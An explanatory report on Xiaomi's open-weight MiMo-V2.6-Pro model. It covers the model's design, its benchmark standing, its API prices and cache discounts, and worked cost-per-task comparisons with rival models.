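# Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro: API pricing, inference speed and licence

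## What did Xiaomi release, and how is a model like this sold?

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a large AI model from Xiaomi, the Chinese company better known abroad for smartphones and electric cars. It takes in text, images, sound and video and produces text. Xiaomi released it on 21 September 2026, US Pacific time, and IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026) puts the release in the early hours of 22 September, Beijing time. Customers can download the model for free and run it on their own machines, or pay Xiaomi the published price to run it for them over the internet.

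Xiaomi released two related models alongside MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026), an article on the technology site VentureBeat. MiMo-V2.6-Flash is smaller and cheaper, and Xiaomi aims it at high-volume work. MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed is a faster version of Pro, which Xiaomi says produces output at up to 20 times the normal speed. UltraSpeed is available only as a hosted service, while Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers downloads of Pro, Flash and a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters.

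Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its output. Pro has about a trillion of them: the testing company Artificial Analysis, in Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, lists 1.0 trillion, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. The more exact figure of 1.02 trillion comes from the model card of the previous version, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, which has the same 42 billion active. (Visitors to the download page will see 524 billion beside Pro's name. Hugging Face counts the entries in the files, and a format that packs two parameters into one entry would give about half the true number, which is the likeliest explanation.)

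The model can handle about 1 million tokens in one request. This limit is called its context window, and Artificial Analysis equates it with some 1,500 A4 pages. Smaller networks convert images and sound into a form the main model can process alongside text. Dotson (2026), in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, gives 681 million parameters for the vision encoder and 308 million for an audio tokenizer. One use is in agents, programs in which a model works through a job step by step with software tools. An agent can take a written instruction and a screenshot together and decide what to click next, without a second model to describe the screenshot first.

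### Tokens, and why there are two prices

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. "The printer jammed again." might be split into six tokens: "The", "printer", "jam", "med", "again" and the full stop. The split depends on the model's vocabulary, so the token count for the same text can differ between models. Artificial Analysis equates a full page with roughly 670 tokens.

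Providers charge separate rates for input and output tokens. Input is everything the customer sends, including instructions, attached documents and the earlier turns of a conversation. Output is everything the model produces. The rates differ because the hardware processes input and output differently. It can process many prompt tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. It has to generate a reply one token at a time, running the model again for each, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 2,000-token document may need only one pass through the model, while a 2,000-token reply normally needs about 2,000.

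The price gap is much narrower than that, because a pass over a whole document takes far more computation than a pass for one token, and hosts generate replies for many customers at once. At launch Xiaomi charged $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, a ratio of two. Dotson quotes $10 and $50 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a ratio of five, so the ratio is partly a commercial choice.

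MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a reasoning model, so before it answers, it generates a working text in which it tries approaches and checks results. Customers pay for these tokens as output, though many applications hide them. For example, if someone asks whether a contract allows early termination, the model might produce 2,850 tokens of working and then a 150-token answer. The customer would pay for 3,000 output tokens, twenty times the number shown on the screen.

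Two models with identical rates can produce very different bills for the same job if one generates many more tokens. Pro generated 140 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. That equals the median for comparable models, although Artificial Analysis labels Pro "somewhat verbose".

### Mixture of experts and open weights

The model has a trillion parameters, but only 42 billion are active for each token because it uses a design called mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a large number of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them to process each token. The rest are not used for that token. Despite the name, experts seldom correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. Their specialisations develop during training and are often hard to describe.

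Pro uses about 4% of its parameters to process each token, so the arithmetic per token is close to that of a model with 42 billion parameters. But the machines have to keep the full trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

A model's weights are its parameters, or most of them, saved as files. When a company publishes the weights, other people can run the model without using the company's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Xiaomi published Pro's weights under the MIT licence, which is short and permissive.

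Xiaomi and much of the press call the model open source, but "open weights" is the safer term because it covers only the parameters, not the training data or code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Amazon (2026), announcing its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, said customers want such models because they can run them on their own hardware and customize them with their own data.

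### Three ways to use the model

Most customers will start with Xiaomi's API, which lets their software send requests to Xiaomi's servers and receive replies. Xiaomi charges by the token. It also offers the model in its own applications, including a desktop client and a coding tool called MiMo Code.

The API is convenient, but its customers depend on Xiaomi's decisions. On 21 October, a month after the new release, Xiaomi shut off MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.5 and moved their API service to the V2.6 family, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). Customers who had tuned a product to an old model had to adapt it to a new one or find the old one elsewhere. Franzen writes that the API is also a harder choice for organisations that restrict the use of servers based in China.

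Other companies can also run the published weights on their own servers and sell access at prices they choose. Dotson reports that Pro and Flash are available on OpenRouter, a broker that offers many models through a single API. OpenRouter passes each request to a host, which may be Xiaomi itself, so buyers who care where their data goes have to check which host handles their requests.

The remaining option is to run the weights on machines that the user owns, or rents and controls. There is no charge per token and nobody can withdraw the model, but the user pays for the machines even when they are idle. The model also needs more powerful hardware than office computers. For the previous version, which is the same size, Dell's model catalogue lists one compatible system, a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

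### How good is it?

The usual measure of what a buyer gets for Pro's low price is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls independent benchmarks of AI models and of the companies that host them. Its Index combines the results of several tests into one score. The version in use at Pro's launch had ten tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions; Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer; and AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files to search.

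Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model at the time. The median among the 114 large open-weight models in its class was 18. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) lists scores of 45 and 44 for its closest rivals, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and 53 for the leading closed models. Grok 4.7, a closed model released the same day, also scored 46.

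Scores from different versions of the Index can't be compared. Pro's predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 54 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), but 26 on the much harder version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. On version 4.3 and its minor revisions, Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor, though comparing its 46 in September with April's 54 would wrongly suggest that Xiaomi's models had got worse.

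The same caution applies to Pro's 46, because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. It dropped three tests, revised others and added two, including FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real software projects on whether a maintainer would accept them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from the maker of Kimi K3, scored 46 on this version, but its weights were not yet public. GLM-5.3 and an October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score among models with publicly available weights, at 32. The announcement gives no score for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights had been public for a month. If Artificial Analysis had retested it, it scored no higher than 32, and GLM-5.3, one point behind it in September, had matched or overtaken it.

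Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the model led all open-weight models on 3 December on the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis scale for comparisons over time. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was therefore fourth at best by December, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and the DeepSeek update, unless there was a tie at 32.

Pro is more likely to rank fifth or lower, because Amazon has since released Ergo. Amazon reports that Ergo scores higher than GLM-5.3 on the coding test DeepSWE (74.2 against 69.5) and on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows (70.0 against 62.2). Descriptions of Pro as the world's top open-weight model, accurate in September, are now out of date.

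The Index also doesn't cover everything Pro can do. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it mainly tests English text. Some of its tests include images, but Artificial Analysis measures speech input and visual reasoning separately, so the score is of little use to a buyer who wants a model for recorded calls or video.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a price and a speed for each model. It measures speed by sending requests to the service and timing the tokens that come back. On launch day, Franzen gave Artificial Analysis's figure for Pro as roughly 134 tokens per second, while Artificial Analysis's own page for the model lists about 51. Measured speed can vary with the load on the servers. For price, Artificial Analysis records the rates Xiaomi sets, which stay the same until Xiaomi changes them. It calculates the cost per task by applying those rates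 to the number of tokens a model used in the tests, then adjusting for how much of the input the servers can typically reuse from earlier requests.

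## What does Xiaomi charge, and what does the 99% cache discount do to a bill?

Xiaomi charges three rates for each model, two for input and one for output. Input tokens cost the full rate when Xiaomi's servers have to process them from scratch (a cache miss), and about a hundredth of that when the servers can reuse work from an earlier request (a cache hit). The input price in most comparisons is the cache-miss rate, which overstates what applications pay when they repeatedly send the same text, as agents do.

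The table gives the rates per million tokens from Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), last updated on 18 November. Accounts in China pay in yuan and overseas accounts in dollars.

| Model and service | Input, cache hit | Input, cache miss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $0.0036 (¥0.025) | $0.435 (¥3.00) | $0.87 (¥6.00) |
| Pro, Batch API | $0.0018 (¥0.0125) | $0.2175 (¥1.50) | $0.435 (¥3.00) |
| Flash | $0.0028 (¥0.02) | $0.14 (¥1.00) | $0.28 (¥2.00) |
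| Flash, Batch API | $0.0014 (¥0.01) | $0.07 (¥0.50) | $0.14 (¥1.00) |

Xiaomi's yuan and dollar prices are nearly equivalent, with full rates that work out to 6.9 yuan to the dollar for Pro and 7.1 for Flash. UltraSpeed, the faster version of Pro, costs ten times as much on all three rates.

Cached input on Pro costs 0.8% as much as uncached input ($0.0036 versus $0.435), a discount of about 99%. Flash's discount is 98%. Pro's low price depends on caching more than its reputation suggests, because its full input rate isn't especially low. At launch, Artificial Analysis called that rate "somewhat expensive" compared with a median of $0.30 for large open-weight models. Pro's output rate was below the median of $1.13.

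Sources from launch give only some of these rates. On launch day, Franzen reported the dollar prices for cache-miss input and for output, for both Pro and Flash. Artificial Analysis listed the same prices for Pro, with a 99% cache discount. In October, IT之家 gave the matching yuan prices and wrote that the V2.6 series had kept the V2.5 rates.

The exact price of a cache hit in September is less certain, because a rounded discount of 99% would fit anything from about $0.002 to $0.0065. But 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), published two days after the launch, also reports that prices stayed at the V2.5 level. Hits on V2.5-Pro already cost ¥0.025 in June, according to IT之家's *小米发布MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed模式，3倍价格10倍输出体验* (2026). So Pro's hit price was very probably the same at launch as in November.

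Only the November price list confirms V2.6's batch rates and the current web-search fee in China. Xiaomi's 22 May list had no Batch API, so the company added it within the next six months. The latest check on any of the rates is from 4 December, when ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) still listed Xiaomi's own Flash service at $0.14 and $0.28, with cache hits rounded to $0.003.

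### Batches, cache writes and web searches

Xiaomi charges half the normal price for all three kinds of token when a customer uses the Batch API, submitting a set of requests and collecting the answers later. This suits large numbers of independent jobs, such as sorting customer emails.

Suppose a company has 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each, puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions in front of every one, and gets 500 tokens of output per email. That is 25 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. With no cache hits, Pro would cost $15.23 at the normal rates, or $7.61 as a batch. If the instructions came from the cache every time, the bill would fall to $6.60, or to $3.30 as a batch if batch requests got as many cache hits.

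The Batch API is a poor fit for agents. Each call in an agent's session includes the reply to the previous call, so the agent would have to wait for one batch to finish before submitting the next. Xiaomi also doesn't offer UltraSpeed through the Batch API.

Some companies charge extra for cache writes, which store the results of a request for later reuse. When Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro in March, it compared its prices with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $6.25 per million tokens written to the cache. Xiaomi's own cache writes were "temporarily free". Eight months later, in November, they were still listed as "Limited-time Free", so Xiaomi could still start charging for them.

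Web searches cost an extra $5 per 1,000 calls overseas and ¥16 in China (about $2.30 at the exchange rate implied by Pro's prices), down from ¥25 in May. An overseas search therefore costs half a cent, enough to buy about 5,700 of Pro's output tokens, or 1.4 million input tokens at the cache-hit price. An agent that searches at every step could easily spend more on searches than on tokens. The text it finds presumably adds to the input as well.

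### The Token Plan

Xiaomi also sells a subscription, the Token Plan, which gives customers a quota of credits to use through coding tools and agents. The quota is separate from a pay-as-you-go balance, so customers can't use one to cover a shortfall in the other.

The plan began on 3 April with four tiers, according to Xiaomi's *Feature Updates* (2026). Later that month ProPakistani (2026) reported annual prices from $63.36 to $1,056. Those figures match monthly prices of $6 and $100 after the 12% discount Xiaomi gave for annual payment.

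When V2.5 launched in April, Xiaomi deducted two credits per V2.5-Pro token and one per token of the smaller V2.5. It deducted 20% less between midnight and 8 a.m. in Beijing, which is the afternoon and early evening in New York. In May it raised each plan's usage allowance to between five and eight times the previous level, at the same price. These terms predate V2.6, so they don't give a reliable price per token for the current Pro.

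### The price cut of May 2026

The current rates date from May 2026, four months before V2.6 came out. In March, MiMo-V2-Pro cost $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and V2.5-Pro had the same prices in April. Both rates doubled for requests with more than 256,000 input tokens.

Xiaomi stopped applying this doubling to Token Plan subscribers on 23 April, but customers who paid by the token waited another month. An earlier edition of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), dated 22 May, still lists the old rates, with cache hits at $0.20, or $0.40 in the longer requests.

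Two days later DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro to $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, a quarter of the original price. Xiaomi adopted the same dollar prices on 27 May. The technology site KOCPC describes DeepSeek's cut as the direct trigger, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) credits improvements to its servers. The two explanations could both be true, since cheaper serving may have made the cut affordable but wouldn't by itself have led Xiaomi to match DeepSeek's prices exactly.

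Xiaomi called the cut permanent and advertised reductions of "up to 99%". It also removed the higher rates for long requests. The table shows how far each of V2.5-Pro's prices fell.

| Per million tokens | Old price, up to 256,000 input tokens | Old price, longer requests | New price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.0036 | 98.2% or 99.1% |
| Input, cache miss | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.435 | 56.5% or 78.3% |
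| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $0.87 | 71.0% or 85.5% |

The 99% price cut applies only to cache hits in long requests. The input price for a short request with no reusable text fell by a little more than half.

This 99% is separate from the 99% cache discount. The May figure compares old and new prices for the same kind of token, so it's now only of historical interest. The cache discount compares the current prices for hits and misses, and it affects every bill. Before the cut, the cache discount on V2.5-Pro was 80%, since a hit cost $0.20 and a miss $1.

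Customers with very long documents gained the most from the new prices. Suppose a customer puts a 300,000-token archive into the prompt and asks separate questions, each with a 2,000-token answer. Under the old prices, the first question cost about $0.61 and each later one about $0.13, assuming the higher rate applied to the whole request. Under the new prices, the first costs $0.13 and each later one less than a third of a cent.

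Some websites still give the old rates as the price after the cut, so a page that lists an 80% cache discount is probably out of date. Apidog, for example, discusses the May announcement but puts V2.5-Pro's cache hits at $0.20, a fifth of the input price. It then compares Xiaomi unfavourably with DeepSeek, whose cache misses cost 120 times as much as its hits, although Xiaomi's ratio was also about 120 after the cut. The mistake may have arisen because Xiaomi published its new price table as an image, which software that collects only a page's text would have missed.

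When V2.6 arrived in September, Xiaomi left the prices alone. Customers of V2.5-Pro got a stronger model for the same money.

### How prefix caching works

A language model computes intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for every token it processes and uses them again for each token that follows. The results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if two requests begin with the same 20,000 tokens, the results for that shared beginning, called a prefix, are the same in both.

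A coding agent typically resends all its earlier prompts, its tool definitions and the conversation history with every new prompt, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts AI models. Often only a few lines have changed since the last one.

Suppose an agent is looking for a bug in a program. A typical exchange with the server would go like this:

1. The agent sends 20,000 tokens: descriptions of its tools, its instructions and some of the program's code. The server has no stored results for this text, so it processes all of it and the customer pays the miss rate. The server keeps the results.
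2. The model replies with a request to run a test. The agent runs it, adds the model's reply and the test results to the end of the prompt, and sends all 22,000 tokens back.
3. The server compares the new prompt with what it has stored, starting at the first token and stopping at the first difference. The first 20,000 tokens match.
4. It loads the stored results for those tokens and processes only the other 2,000. The customer pays the hit rate for 20,000 tokens and the miss rate for 2,000.
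5. The model generates its next reply from the full prompt, at the normal output rate.

On a cache hit, the model still generates a new answer and has the whole prompt available, just as it would without caching. Reuse can also shorten the wait for a reply, as Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* notes, because the server has less to process before it can begin.

### What causes a miss

The match has to start at the first token and continue without a break, so the server can't reuse anything after a change. For instance, some applications put the current time at the top of the prompt. When 14:03 becomes 14:04, the server can reuse only the few tokens before the time and has to process the rest again, even though that text is identical. Moving the time to the end of the prompt avoids this.

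For the same reason, the company in the email example saves money only if the instructions come first in each prompt. If the email came first, the prompts would differ from the start and the servers could reuse almost nothing. The normal price would rise from $6.60 back to $15.23, even though each request contained the same words as before.

Changes to an agent's tools can be costly too. The API of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, builds the prefix from the tool list, then the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the messages. On a system like that, adding a tool mid-session or listing the same tools in a different order changes the beginning of the prompt. The order can change if a program rebuilds the list for each call. MiniMax recommends putting fixed content first and variable content last.

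Other misses are outside the customer's control. Stored results take up memory, so a host has to delete old ones eventually, and if an agent pauses for too long, its prefix may expire. A request also has to reach a machine that can access the stored results. Cloudflare lets customers attach a session identifier to their requests to make this more likely, and Mistral AI has a similar setting but warns that it doesn't guarantee a hit.

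Very short prompts may not qualify for caching. MiniMax, for example, caches only prompts of at least 512 input tokens. Hosts also tend to store cached results in fixed-size blocks, so a match counts only up to the last complete block. Morph, which hosts open-weight models, matches prompts this way. Each request may therefore miss the discount on part of a block, which hardly matters for a long prompt.

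Many APIs report how many input tokens were cache hits, and Morph and MiniMax include the number with each reply. Checking this number is the simplest way to find a caching problem, such as a badly placed timestamp, which doesn't affect the answers and would otherwise show up only on the bill.

### From hit rate to input price

The hit rate, *h*, is the share of input tokens that are cache hits. The average price of a million input tokens on Pro is then

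0.435(1 − *h*) + 0.0036*h* dollars.

With no hits, this is the full $0.435. At a hit rate of 0.5 it is $0.219, and at 0.9 it is $0.047.

Cache hits are so cheap that the input cost depends almost entirely on the misses. At a 90% hit rate, the 10% of tokens that miss the cache account for 93% of the input cost. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of misses and cuts the average input price from $0.047 to $0.025.

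Cache hit rates this high are realistic for agents. SambaNova, a chip company that also hosts models, says sustained traffic typically reaches 90% or more once its servers have processed the same prefix a few times. Xiaomi's average for V2.5 was 93%, and above 95% for frequent users, according to BestHub's *How Xiaomi’s MiMo V2.5 Achieves 99% API Price Cut*. If the 93% average counts tokens rather than requests, the average input price is about $0.034 per million tokens. Someone who sends unrelated questions with no shared instructions would get few cache hits and pay close to the full price.

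A 99% discount is also worth much more than the 90% that Mistral AI gives, because a cache hit costs about a hundredth of the full price instead of a tenth. With Pro's full rate and a hit rate of 90%, a 90% discount would raise the average input price from $0.047 to $0.083. Morph's discounts on other open-weight models range from roughly 80% for GLM-5.3 to 93% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The formula also gives the cache hit rate at which Pro's discount makes up for its above-median input rate. Compared with a model that charges $0.30 for all input, Pro's input is cheaper once the hit rate passes 31%. If the other model discounts hits by 90%, Pro needs a hit rate of about 84%. An agent would usually reach that, but a chatbot with short conversations might not.

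### The cost of one agent session

An agent might make 50 calls to finish a job, starting with a prompt of 20,000 tokens. Each call produces 1,000 output tokens, which the agent adds to the prompt along with 1,000 tokens of new material, such as test results. The prompt grows by 2,000 tokens per call and reaches 118,000 by the last one.

The 50 prompts add up to 3.45 million input tokens. Only 118,000 of these are new, because the first call sends 20,000 and each of the 49 later calls adds 2,000. The other 3.33 million are repeats, so the hit rate is almost 97% if they are all read from the cache. The model also generates 50,000 output tokens.

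| | Tokens | Pro, no caching | Pro, with caching | V2.5-Pro at April prices, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | $0.051 | $0.051 | $0.118 |
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | $1.449 | $0.012 | $0.666 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.044 | $0.044 | $0.150 |
| Total | | $1.54 | $0.11 | $0.93 |

Caching reduces the bill by 93%, because the customer would otherwise spend most of the money on sending the same text repeatedly. With caching, repeated input makes up 97% of input tokens but only 11% of the bill. Nearly all the rest is split about equally between new input and output.

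In April, the same session on V2.5-Pro cost almost nine times as much, with the same cache hits. The lower price of cache hits accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. The rest comes from the cuts to the headline prices of $1 and $3, which got more attention.

If Xiaomi gave a 90% cache discount instead of 99%, the session would cost $0.24. On Flash it would cost $0.04, although a weaker model might need more calls to do the same job.

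The example counts the model's output as new input the first time the agent sends it back. Some servers can reuse their computations from generating that output, which would reduce the total to about $0.09. A surcharge on cache writes of a quarter of the input price, like Anthropic's, would raise it to $0.12. Twenty web searches would add $0.10, nearly doubling the bill.

A single cache failure can be just as expensive if it comes late. Input for the last call normally costs about $0.0013. If the cache has expired by then, or the agent has changed something at the start of the prompt, all 118,000 tokens become misses and the input costs $0.051, which raises the cost of the session by almost half. If this happens on every call, the session costs $1.54, as shown in the first price column.

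Cheap cache hits also reduce the savings from shortening an agent's history. Developers often have the model summarise a long history so that later calls carry fewer tokens. Suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long and the summary 10,000. On Pro, producing the summary and then processing it as new input costs about $0.013, and each later call saves $0.0003, so the summary takes about 40 more calls to pay for itself. At V2.5-Pro's April prices, it would have done so by the fourth call. A summary can still be useful when the history approaches the 1-million-token limit or when old material makes the answers worse, but it saves little money in a session of this length.

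## What does a finished task cost, compared with other models?

At launch, MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost an average of $0.13 per task on the Intelligence Index. Grok 4.7, the closed model with the same score, reportedly cost $3.74, about 29 times as much. Grok 4.7's list prices, $2 for input and $6 for output, are only about five and seven times Pro's. The rest of the gap comes from how many tokens each model uses and the price of reusing earlier tokens.

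### Why the price per token misleads

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. A model that reasons at length produces more output, and an agent that takes more steps resends its history more often. If the attempt fails, somebody pays for another one or finishes the job by hand. Franzen (2026), in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, argues that teams running agents should therefore look at the cost of successfully finishing a task.

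Grok 4.7 has the same token prices as Grok 4.6, but it writes so much more that its cost per task roughly doubles at the highest effort setting, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) presents this extra work as an improvement, describing a model that works longer on difficult tasks and checks its own results more carefully.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 is a similar case. It used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) concluded that without promotional pricing the model would cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which also scored higher.

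A model with a higher token price can also cost less per task. In July, GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens and Grok 4.5 cost $6, but Techzine expected Grok to be cheaper in practice because GLM reasoned for so long. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured almost equal costs, $0.32 per task for GLM-5.2 and $0.31 for Grok 4.5, and Grok scored three points higher.

Small models aren't reliably cheap either. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists a cost of $0.48 per task for the Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters, and $0.05 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the trillion-parameter predecessor of V2.6-Pro. The Qwen model also scored eight points lower.

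Xiaomi left its API prices unchanged, but the cost per task rose from $0.05 for V2.5-Pro to $0.13 for V2.6-Pro on closely related versions of the Index. The newer model evidently uses many more tokens or gets fewer cache hits. It's also far more capable, but a company that found V2.5-Pro good enough may pay more without benefiting.

Xiaomi tried to limit growth in the number of turns and tokens the model uses. 新智元 reports that both kept growing in training runs without a detailed grader, while the grader Xiaomi used steered the model towards shorter solutions.

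### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

The method has four steps:

1. Artificial Analysis runs the model on every test in the Index and takes the token counts from the provider's API, where the provider reports them.
2. It multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by the matching price. The kinds are input, cache hits, cache writes, reasoning and answers. The price is either the developer's own rate or the median across all the companies that host the model.
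3. It divides the total for each test by the number of tasks in that test.
4. It averages the results, giving each test the same weight as in the Index score.

For cache hits, it uses live measurements of the model's typical hit rate instead of the rate on the day of the test. An unusually high or low hit rate during the test therefore has little effect on the published cost, but that cost can change later even if the model and its prices don't.

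The weights matter because the tests differ in size. Version 5.0.1 of the Index has 3,000 short factual questions in AA-Omniscience and 91 office tasks in AA-Briefcase, each of which may take an agent up to 500 turns. Both tests have a weight of 15%. If a question cost $0.002 and an office task cost $1, a plain average over all 3,091 tasks would be about $0.03, but weighting the two tests equally would give about $0.50.

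Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, describing it as a plain average of cost per task. By September its definition included the weights, which is one reason not to compare a June figure with a September one.

Cost per task is also an average over every task the model attempted, including those with wrong answers, which cost as much to produce as right ones.

### Pro's launch figures

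The 140 million output tokens that Pro generated over the whole Index cost about $122 at list price. Input tokens are charged in addition, so the full run cost more than that.

Pro's list prices look ordinary for a large open-weight model, with input 45% above the median for that class and output 23% below it. Without caching, Pro would be cheaper than a model with both median prices only on jobs with more than about half as many output tokens as input tokens. Translation might meet that threshold, but agentic tasks fall well short because they use far more input than output.

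Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests, and Pro's cost has doubled. Around the end of November, Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi* listed a cost of $0.26 per task and a score of 30 on version 5.0.2. Xiaomi hadn't changed its prices, so the increase reflects the new tests and perhaps a different cache hit rate.

The smaller Flash model scored 27 and cost $0.13 per task on the same version. Its blended price, an average that assumes seven cached and two uncached input tokens for every output token, is $0.06 per million tokens, against $0.18 for Pro. Flash costs a third as much as Pro per token but half as much per task, probably because it uses more tokens for the same work.

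### Measured costs of other models

The table collects costs per task from three generations of the Index. Only figures from the same generation are comparable.

| Index version | Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |
| 4.1 | July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| 4.1 | July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | $0.26 |
| 4.1 | July | Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
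| 4.1 | July | Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| 4.1 | July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| 4.1 | July | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| 4.3 | before 27 October | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 | $0.05 |
| 4.3 | before 27 October | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | $2.49 |
| 4.3 | September | **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | 46 | $0.13 |
| 4.3 | September | Grok 4.7 | 46 | $3.74 |
| 5.0 | after 27 October | Grok 4.6 | 31 | $4.68 |
| 5.0 | late November | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 27 | $0.13 |
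| 5.0 | late November | **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | 30 | $0.26 |

新智元 published the Grok 4.7 figure two days after the launch. It fits the other evidence, since even Grok 4.6, which is cheaper to run than Grok 4.7, costs 18 times as much per task as Pro on version 5 and scores one point higher.

The nearest figures for a leading closed model are from the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 matched Claude Fable 5 at a 26% lower cost per task, or about $2 if Fable 5's cost was still $2.75. In September, Opus 5 scored about 51 against Pro's 46.

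Grok 4.6 also shows why models can differ much more in cost per task than in price. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* reports that the model used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens on version 5, or 57 input tokens for every output token. Without caching, those tokens would cost about $9,580 at Grok's rates and $2,050 at Pro's, a ratio of 4.7.

If 90% of the input came from the cache, Grok's 75% cache discount would reduce its total to about $3,440. Pro's discount is 99%, so the same tokens would cost about $280 at its rates. Grok's total would then be about 12 times Pro's. Differences in token use, cache hit rates and the weighting of the tests presumably account for the rest of the 18-fold gap.

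### List prices of its closest rivals

For several of Pro's competitors, token prices are the better guide because they are from the month Pro launched. The table combines each model's input and output prices into the cost of one job with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, which PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) treats as a representative agent task. The table assumes no caching and the same token use for every model. Most of the prices are from Franzen's September comparison, but Kimi K3's are from July.

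| Model | Score, September | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 46 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | below 46 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.09 |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | 46 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.037 |
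| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | 39 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.032 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 39 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.016 |

GLM-5.3, the cheapest of the models that scored within two points of Pro, costs nearly four times as much as Pro for this job. Gemini 3.8 Flash is closer in cost, but its prices are due to double on 1 January 2027.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Pro's main competitor on price. In September it was seven points behind Pro, which could justify paying more for Pro. DeepSeek's October update scored 32 on version 5 of the Index, two points above Pro. If DeepSeek's prices haven't risen since September, a buyer who can run jobs off-peak has a good reason to try it first. Which of the two costs less in long agent sessions depends on DeepSeek's cache price and the number of tokens each model uses.

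DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro has become more expensive. In May it had the same prices that Pro has now, but by September Franzen listed it at $0.66 and $1.98 off-peak and double that at peak hours. His table has at least one outdated entry, since it gives V2.5-Pro's old prices of $1 and $3, which Xiaomi had dropped in May. The DeepSeek entry is less likely to be outdated, because its prices are higher than those from May and follow a new peak and off-peak scheme.

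### The October results

On 15 October, Xiaomi publicised results from two testing organisations, Artificial Analysis and Arena. 快科技's *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周* (2026) reports costs for two of the tests:

- On FrontierCode 1.1, an earlier version of the coding test now in the Index, Pro scored 45% at an average of $0.18 per task.
- On Agent Arena, which uses sessions in which real users put agents to work, it cost about $0.11 per task.

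Pro ranked first among open-weight models on both. Xiaomi also said that Pro was on the Pareto frontier in both, meaning that no cheaper model on the list scored as well or better. Even a model with a modest score can be on that frontier if it is very cheap.

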